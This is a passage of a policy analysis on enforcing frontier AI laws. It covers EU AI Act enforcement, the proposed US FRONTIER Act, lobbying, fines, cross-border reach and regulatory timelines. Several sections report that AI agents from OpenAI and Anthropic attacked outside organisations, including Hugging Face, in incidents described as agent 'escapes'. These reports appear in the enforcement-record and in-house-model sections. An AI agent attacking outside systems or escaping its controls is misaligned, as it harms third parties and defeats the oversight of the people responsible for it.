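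Anthropic's draft federal bill is the most direct example. Its limits on the power to halt a model suit the company. But according to Baker Botts, the draft also contains whistleblower protection, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had removed from their own text. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that the draft would override some state laws, and says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Because that statement was conditional, the charge is fair only if the draft is not a strong law.

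Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and that Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave their own money. The group's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, 20 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. The New York Times reported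 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. These figures date from early in the campaign and are incomplete.

Spending on this scale shows that companies want influence, but not that they have obtained it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for evidence that industry pressure moved a policy away from the public interest. That is hard to show here, partly because the money came from opposing sides. Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the bills the industry fought over, won his seat in Congress.

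Agreement between rivals is a better warning sign. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, under which a repeat violation costs at most 24 minutes of the example developer's revenue. Their support may mean that the law is reasonable, but it may also mean that the fines are too small to worry them.

The firms' influence could also affect enforcement. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, and in Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, pressure on any one attorney general would have less effect, because those in other states could also sue.

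### The case for supervising a few firms closely

A regulator can also afford to supervise a few firms far more closely than it could supervise every restaurant. If it assigned ten specialists to each of 12 developers and paid each specialist $300,000 a year, the salaries would total $36 million a year, or about five hours' revenue for the developer in the table.

Bank regulators already assign dedicated staff to the largest banks. The European Central Bank directly supervises roughly 110 of the largest banking groups in the countries that have joined its supervisory system, with a permanent team for each. It charges the banks more than €600 million a year in total. In the United States, examiners work inside the biggest banks throughout the year. They read internal reports, question managers and can require changes long before a bank breaks a rule.

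Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank of a given size may get close attention in one district and less in another. The banks that received more attention had safer loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly or earn less. The researchers could not assign supervisors at random, so some unmeasured difference between the banks might explain part of the result.

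Even regulators who know a firm well may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the usual number for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. The New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failings in the run-up to the 2008 crisis, and he found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

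Banking law has some protections against this. Supervisors rotate examiners between banks, and for a year after leaving, senior American examiners may not work for a bank they supervised. The summary of the FRONTIER Act by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no such rule for the Under Secretary's staff. The bill requires large developers to pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register. Congress could extend the fees to cover all supervision and have officials from different teams review each developer every two years. The one-year ban would be harder to copy because, with so few employers in the field, it might discourage the best candidates from joining the regulator unless the government paid them during that year.

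Regular supervision would also make large fines less important. If a resident team finds in March that a weapons test was too small, it can have the developer repeat the test in April, while a penalty case over the same test might take years.

### The Digital Markets Act as a test

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the closest existing test of a code for a few powerful technology firms. It bars the largest online platforms from favouring their own services or trapping the businesses that depend on them. The Commission designated six companies in September 2023 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and added Booking in May 2024. It can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

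The companies had to comply from March 2024, and the Commission opened its first investigations that month. In April 2025 it fined Apple for stopping app makers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta for making users either pay or accept advertising based on their combined personal data. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million. The percentages below are approximate because they require converting from euros.

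| Company | Fine | Share of worldwide revenue | Time since the investigation opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | €500 million | 0.15% | 13 months |
| Meta | €200 million | 0.14% | 13 months |
| Google | €890 million | 0.25% | 28 months |

These fines are between 1.4 and 2.5 per cent of the legal maximum. If the Commission applied the same fractions to the AI Act's ceiling, a developer with $65 billion in turnover would pay between $27 million and $49 million, or four to seven hours' revenue. The comparison is rough, since these were the first fines under a new law and later ones may be larger. But it suggests that the percentages in the first table are a poor guide to what a developer would pay. On these figures, if a judge imposed the full daily amount, a developer that broke an ordinary duty in the FRONTIER Act for two months could pay more than it would in the EU.

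The companies have contested most of the important decisions. ByteDance challenged its designation and lost, and Apple and Meta asked the General Court to annul their fines. President Trump also put pressure on the EU after the fine on Google, accusing it of "robbing" American companies and threatening it with serious consequences, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

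Yet Apple, Meta and Google did change their products. Apple opened the iPhone to other app stores in the EU in March 2024. In June 2025, as a deadline for possible daily penalties approached, it relaxed the rules that had led to its fine, but also introduced new fees that many app makers disliked. Meta agreed that from January 2026 it would let EU users choose advertising based on less personal data. According to etailment, Google had stopped favoring its other services in search results by mid-September 2026.

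The prospect of daily penalties probably had more effect than the fines, because Apple could treat €500 million as a past expense but would have had to keep paying for every day it failed to comply. Under the DMA, these penalties can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for fines but not daily penalties. The Commission could fine a developer again for ignoring an order, but it would need a new decision each time. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines are better designed in this respect, though the amounts are small for the largest companies.

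Frontier AI will be harder to police than online platforms because nobody outside a developer can see a skipped safety test. Companies such as Spotify and Epic Games could see what Apple's rules did to their apps, and they complained loudly. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The whistleblower channel probably matters most for safety.

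### The enforcement record so far

South Korea's science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. During that time it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The act has no enforcement record because of this policy.

The best-known allegation under California's SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, violating both the framework and the law. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for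 models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

The rating and the framework's text are documented, and the two sides disagree mainly about what the text means. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 since. In ECO's report, Virkkunen said several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but she did not name the states or the laws they were using.

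The EU has gone furthest. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak's report appeared three days earlier. That may be the date Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

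One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request, but under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for failing to answer or for giving a false or incomplete answer.

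Virkkunen has confirmed that the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's report of 9 November, the Commission sent the questions the previous Friday, while unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it contacted both firms in October. Virkkunen also said the companies had reported such incidents to the AI Office.

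Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found in breach of the AI Act.

A formal case would have to settle whether the act covers the incidents at all. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that this exemption puts testing outside the act. The Commission could argue that agents which attack a real company over the internet are no longer in a laboratory. The companies would answer that the act defines real-world testing as deliberate, and that nobody planned these attacks. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding the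 dispute by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. That argument is strongest if the same model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market.

The attacks on Hugging Face also took place in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, though the duties had applied for almost a year. A developer could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct from that period. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show that the weaknesses continued after its powers began.

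Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked questions quickly but imposed no penalties, which is reasonable while it is still gathering evidence. If it opens proceedings in January 2027 and takes as long as it did with Apple and Meta, it will reach a decision in February 2028.

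## Reaching developers that operate across borders

A country can pass a law that covers every AI developer in the world, but it can enforce that law only against people and property it can reach. Most frontier AI laws depend on developers wanting access to the country's market. A developer that wants customers there has to deal with the regulator, but one that only publishes its weights online can often ignore the regulator.

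### What gives a government power over a foreign company

Two disputes outside frontier AI illustrate that a foreign company is more likely to comply with a country's law when it needs that country's market. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office after a judge threatened to arrest its legal representative. The judge then ordered X blocked across Brazil for lacking a representative, and seized about $3 million from the accounts of X and Starlink, another company that Elon Musk controls. X appointed a new representative, paid its fines and returned in October. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, had much less to lose there. Regulators in four EU countries fined it about €96 million between 2022 and 2024, and it does not appear to have paid. American courts do not normally enforce foreign fines, so the regulators can't easily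 collect in the United States either.

The largest American AI developers resemble X more than Clearview, since they have European customers, staff and subsidiaries. Article 54 of the AI Act requires developers without an office in the EU to appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years, responds to the AI Office, and must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but only the developer has to pay a fine. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local agent.

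A government can also pressure companies that stand between the developer and its users. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek to meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, she turned in June to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*. Italy had blocked the app earlier that year. However, anyone can still download a model's weights from a hosting site after its app is removed.

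Countries that supply chips or host data centres have power over the developers that rely on them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885* describes a bill that would require a licence for exports to countries of concern and make sellers offer the chips to American buyers first. Congress could instead make safety duties a condition of the licence. That would affect a Chinese developer with no American customers, but only while it needs American chips.

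### The EU act and the FRONTIER Act abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Supplying a model to a single European business would probably count as placing it on the market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that Europe therefore needs no new law to deal with models like Anthropic's Mythos.

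The U.S. House bill covers an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would cover a Chinese developer that sells access to Americans, but not one that sells only in China and Brazil.

The words "foreign commerce" do little to extend the bill to conduct abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. An American judge would probably make a Chinese developer publish a report on a model it sells in California, but might refuse to apply the bill to a model the developer uses only in Hangzhou.

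The bill also counts development spending only if the developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese laboratory that spent $5 billion on local engineers, electricity and chips could argue that none of that money counts, which would leave it in the lowest tier, with no duty to have a framework or an audit. An American company with the same budget and revenue would be a large developer. Congress could avoid this by deleting the phrase from the definition of spending.

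The table compares what each text offers against a developer with no local office.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Required before release, except for some open models | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Fine | Commission can impose it, but collect only from assets in the EU | Court can impose it by default, but collect only from assets in the US |
| Halting a model | Withdrawal from the EU market | Emergency order, which also binds those who knowingly act in concert with the developer |

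In both cases, the government's best option may be to stop local companies from doing business with the developer. Article 93 of the AI Act does not provide for this, since it applies to the developer, not to the cloud companies and websites that distribute its model.

### Models that stay on the developer's premises

A law that applies to models placed on the market may miss one that its developer uses only in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face. METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

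*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the case for covering models that developers use only internally. The act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that lets it do things, such as a coding agent with access to a company's computers. The act covers a system once a developer puts it into service, even for the developer's own use. Under Recital 97, in the act's introductory text, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer that gives its engineers a coding agent built on its own model would therefore have placed that model on the market without selling it to anyone.

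The same recital contains two exemptions. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, an exemption repeated in the act's definition of a general-purpose model. It also excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer would rely on both exemptions. The Commission could answer that an agent that writes much of the next commercial model is essential to a product. Pistillo calls the question open. A recital also cannot override the articles of an EU law.

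Even if the argument succeeds, putting a system into service counts only when the use is in the EU. An agent available to engineers in Dublin or Munich might qualify, but one confined to San Francisco would not. A developer could therefore avoid the act by cutting off its European staff, unless they used the system's output. The FRONTIER Act deals with in-house use more directly. It covers models "made available or used" in commerce, and it requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. But the limits on American law abroad restrict that duty for foreign laboratories. Rules on internal use will probably work only in the laboratory's own country.

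The Commission is in a weak position when a developer keeps a model off the European market, as it learned in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting hands-on access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos directly, even though it had no frontier AI statute behind it. The Commission's power to demand access took effect that August, but for an unreleased model, expertise and a good relationship with the developer may still matter more than that power.

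### Sign, adapt, delay or refuse

A developer facing strict rules in one market can follow them worldwide, build a separate version for that market, hold its product back, or refuse to comply. Developers had to choose when the EU introduced its code of practice. Kroet (2025) reports that some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic signed too. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, after several small firms left and a few others joined. The list included none of the leading Chinese developers.

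Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the duties that chapter covers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines. Companies may sign for these benefits, so the number of signatures is only modest evidence that developers accept the rules.

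The most systematic evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, the study tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as limited computing capacity or missing language support.

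The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. Britain has similar data protection law but no AI Act, and the gap between it and the EU was only four percentage points. Stricter enforcement of data protection in the EU could explain all of that gap. Neither market had delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026, although the act's duties already applied. But the Commission could not yet impose fines, and the researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*).

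| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in the US and UK in March 2023, in the EU in July | Questions from Ireland's data regulator |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | 71-day delay in 2024 | None in detail |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences from September 2024 excluded EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" regulation |
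| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in the US in December 2024, in the EU and UK in February 2025 | None in detail |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Withheld in June 2026 with no date | Digital Markets Act |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June 2026, restored from 1 July | US export controls |

A developer's stated reason may also be a negotiating position. Apple said the Commission had rejected every proposal it made for protecting users' data (Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*). A Commission spokesperson replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch of Siri AI, and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months (PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*). Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in Europe, so the result was a regional version as well as a delay.

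Withholding a product does not keep everyone from using it. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were using VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, to reach tools such as Sora. Meta's licence terms have a similar weakness, because no technical barrier stops a European from running downloaded weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into its own product takes on the developer's duties. Meta's exclusion could therefore make a small European firm responsible for a model it did not train.

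### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argued that companies adopt a strict rule worldwide if the market that requires it is too large to leave and running two versions costs more than running one. Other countries may then copy the rule, partly because their own companies already follow it.

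Under this theory, frontier safety duties should spread more easily than rules on products. A developer trains a model once and would gain little by testing only the European copy for weapons risks, but it can easily switch off a feature or add a consent form in one region. After Italy's data regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. It also let users worldwide switch off their chat history.

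The evidence since 2025 supports the prediction only in part. The big signatories apply one safety framework to all their models, but most had published frameworks before the code existed. Meta has one too, although it refused to sign the code. The requirement to publish a summary of training data is a better test, because few companies did that voluntarily. A year after the duty began, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published one. Some may have had only older models, which have until August 2027, but publishing a summary has clearly not become standard practice worldwide.

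The evidence that other governments copy the EU is also mixed. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws that sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, but no jurisdiction outside Europe appears to have adopted the EU's frontier duties in full. California, New York and Illinois chose a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and gave no regulator the power to designate models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe already required much of what Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September, such as outside evaluators. His proposals resemble the EU's rules, but Amodei did not say he was following them.

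Some observers think the influence now runs the other way. *AI report card update!* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, expected a "Washington effect" to endure and noted that a year of promises in Britain had produced little binding AI law. *Becoming Ungovernable*, a commentary from March 2026, argued that European governments had once regarded regulation as a form of leadership but now treated it as a burden. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules in July 2026 supports this view, although it did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, predicts that countries now avoiding AI regulation will soon return to it because of the risk of serious incidents (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). If they do, the incidents may have influenced them more than the EU did.

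### American pressure on European rules

The US government has opposed the EU's digital rules since early 2025. It lobbied against the draft code of practice that April, and after companies signed the code in August, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. In December 2025 the State Department denied visas to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the EU's digital laws.

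In July 2026, members of Congress called for an investigation of EU tech rules under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, President Trump said he would open one, citing fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). The lawmakers had named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act but not the AI Act, which would be an obvious addition if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

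Congress has considered making this pressure more systematic. *Eliminating Foreign Barriers to the United States Full AI Stack* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an amendment proposed in June, would have directed the Commerce Department to work against foreign barriers to American AI exports and set up a hotline for companies to report them. If Congress passed both this and the FRONTIER Act, American diplomats could be opposing foreign safety duties that resemble those in U.S. law.

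It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU relaxed its AI rules while the United States was complaining, but more than 40 European companies had also asked for a delay in July 2025. The Commission sent its first formal questions to American developers a month after Trump's announcement. Chapman's *'Tide is turning': EU leaders call Trump's bluff* reports that by late November some European diplomats were less worried about a clash, partly because of the Republicans' midterm defeat. EU leaders were discussing a levy on large technology companies despite American opposition, though TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* notes that the levy would need every member state's agreement.

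Europe's dependence on American models may be a more serious constraint than tariffs. A regulator will hesitate to order a foreign model off the market if local hospitals and companies rely on it. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, European users lost access because of an order that no European official had a part in. The Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and Virkkunen said the episode proved the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

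### Open weights from abroad

Chinese developers publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and EU law applies to them too. In October 2026 Virkkunen told reporters that several Chinese companies were among those that had received the Commission's binding requests for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests will show whether these companies answer a European regulator. A company that sells access to its model through a European cloud service has a reason to reply, but one that only publishes model files can ignore the request.

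A country could instead regulate the companies that use such a model. It could forbid banks and hospitals to run the model, and cloud companies to offer it, unless the developer has published a safety framework. Most commercial use would probably stop, because businesses can't easily hide the software they rely on. But criminals would still run the model on rented servers, and the frontier laws exist largely because of such people.

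The argument that a national code handicaps the firms that obey it starts from this difference in enforcement. Brandt, the fictional large developer, has offices, bank accounts and customers that a court can reach, while a foreign rival that publishes weights has none of these. If Brandt must hold a model back for safety reasons and the rival releases an equivalent, Brandt loses sales and the public is no safer. Rules that cost every developer the same amount also favour large ones. If compliance took 50 employees at $400,000 each, the $20 million cost would be 0.03 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $65 billion a year, but almost 7 per cent for one earning $300 million. The American texts spare smaller companies the heavier duties, while the EU's threshold depends on computation alone.

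There is little sign of such a handicap so far. The developers with the strongest models signed the EU code, kept releasing models in Europe and grew quickly. A foreign rival that wants European or American business customers has the same legal duties as Brandt, and customers may not trust one that ignores them. Chinese developers also face rules at home, where companies must register public chatbots and control what they say. But the laws tested so far mostly require documents and reports. No one has yet seen what happens when a code makes a developer hold back a model that a foreign competitor then publishes.

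How long a regulator could usefully hold a model would then depend on the size of the developer's lead. CEPS puts the gap between a new frontier capability and its open equivalent at about six months, and argues that defenders can use this time to prepare. If a regulator held Brandt's model for two months while hospitals and software companies fixed the flaws the model could find, Brandt would still have a four-month lead. After a six-month hold, Brandt would have no lead, and attackers could use the equivalent open model anyway. A regulator should therefore keep holds short and use them to get defensive work done.

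### Recognising each other's checks

No two governments appear to have agreed to accept each other's safety assessments of frontier models. A developer can already reuse much of its paperwork, because the laws have similar requirements. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework to draw on widely accepted international practice, so a developer could base its American framework on the one it wrote for the EU code. It would still have to report the same incident separately to each government, on different forms and by different deadlines.

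Drug regulation offers a model for closer cooperation between countries. Since 2019, American and EU regulators have generally relied on each other's inspections of drug factories, although each still decides which drugs to approve. They first signed an agreement in 1998, but took almost 20 years to become confident enough in each other's inspectors to use it. Frontier AI regulators could similarly share test results while each decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Government AI institutes from several countries have run joint tests since 2024, partly to learn why the same model can score differently when different teams test it.

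If countries accepted each other's safety tests, developers would not have to repeat them and regulators could share scarce specialists. Developers would also have an incentive to seek approval from the least demanding country, as critics have long accused internet companies based in Ireland of doing. Drug regulators dealt with this problem by auditing one another before relying on each other's factory inspections. But the results of testing whether a model could help someone build weapons are far more sensitive than those of a factory inspection, and the EU and United States would have to trust each other with them while the United States is threatening the EU with tariffs over its digital laws.

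## Keeping the code current

Frontier developers release new models every few weeks, while a legislature may need years to pass or amend a law. Parts of a safety code can therefore be out of date before they take effect. Most codes let officials change some rules without a new statute. This is faster, but it gives those officials, and the companies that lobby them, more influence over what the law requires.

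### How long the rules take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and could enforce its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, about 63 months later. Passing the act and bringing it into force took 39 of those months, and the transition periods took the other 24. The delay for frontier models was shorter, because the original proposal had no chapter on them. Counting from the compromise of December 2023, it was almost 32 months. California's SB 53 took effect within a year of its introduction, but it needed no new regulator, technical standards or licensed auditors.

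The U.S. House bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs, and the largest developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence. If the Under Secretary uses all 180 days and grants a licence the same day, the deadline for starting the first required assessment falls about 18 months after enactment. The IVO then has up to six months to deliver its first report, so the government could receive it as late as two years after enactment.

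Both figures are optimistic, because reviewing an applicant's plan will take time and American regulators often miss deadlines that Congress sets. By July 2013, three years after the Dodd-Frank Act, they had missed more than half of the Act's rulemaking deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Congress may not act soon either. At the December panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a bill to become law within a year. If one passed at the end of 2027, the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until the middle of 2029.

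METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models might change in the meantime. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in May, using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months.

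| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 70 times | About 300 times |
| 4 months | About 23 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | About 6 times | About 11 times |

METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, a model 18 months later could do tasks that take a person about nine working weeks. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether the trend has continued. In March it also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 23-fold increase in the horizon would not make a model 23 times more useful for making a nerve agent. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, the first IVOs would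 assess models quite different from those the bill's drafters knew.

### Tools for changing the rules

| Tool | Example | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU AI Act, compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, extendable to six |
| Agency rule | FRONTIER Act, minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary | First rules due in 180 days |
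| Revised code of practice | EU code for general-purpose models | Experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | First code took over nine months |
| Adjustable threshold | FRONTIER Act, compute, revenue and spending | Under Secretary, upwards only | At least 180 days after the final rule |
| Regular review | FRONTIER Act, framework rules | Under Secretary | Every year |
| Expiry date | June draft, safety duties and bar on state laws | Congress | Three years |
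| Duty defined by outcome | FRONTIER Act, "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | IVO, under the regulator's rules | No amendment needed |

A delegated act is a rule by which the Commission changes details of an EU law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can use one to raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations as algorithms and hardware improve. A majority of the European Parliament's members or a qualified majority of the member states' governments in the Council can block the act. Either body can also revoke the power at any time. The power renews every five years, next in August 2029, unless one of them opposes the extension. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold yet.

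The FRONTIER Act relies on ordinary agency rules. Federal law lets an agency skip the usual draft and public comments when it has "good cause", such as an emergency. The bill adopts this exception, so the Under Secretary could issue a new testing requirement within days of discovering a serious danger. Courts interpret the exception narrowly, and a developer would probably challenge a rule that it had no chance to comment on.

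A code of practice can be more detailed than a statute because developers do not have to follow it. Experts began drafting the EU's first code in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, two months after the AI Act's deadline. A revision could be faster, but the experts would again have to consult the companies that best understand the technology.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, and each large developer to review its own framework every year. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would release 13 between reviews. The Under Secretary does not have to change the requirements after reviewing them. If the Under Secretary never issued the first set of requirements, a court could order the official to act but generally could not dictate what they contain.

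The United States has a stronger way to make regulators meet deadlines. In 1984 Congress amended the federal law on hazardous waste so that bans on burying untreated waste would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time. This gave companies that wanted workable standards a reason to press the agency to finish, and it completed the last set in May 1990, when the final deadline fell. A safety code could likewise set default requirements for frameworks, which would apply from day 181 unless the regulator had issued better ones. It could also require the largest developers to hire an outside assessor of their choice if no assessor has a licence after a year.

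Outcome-based duties need the fewest amendments. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which can be applied to any kind of model. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This gives IVOs a reason to keep their tests current without Congress naming any test. However, someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable in each case, and two IVOs could decide differently about similar models.

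### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and excludes others. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. However, the bill allows only increases, so the Under Secretary cannot lower a threshold even if the evidence supports a reduction. Every two years, the Under Secretary must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

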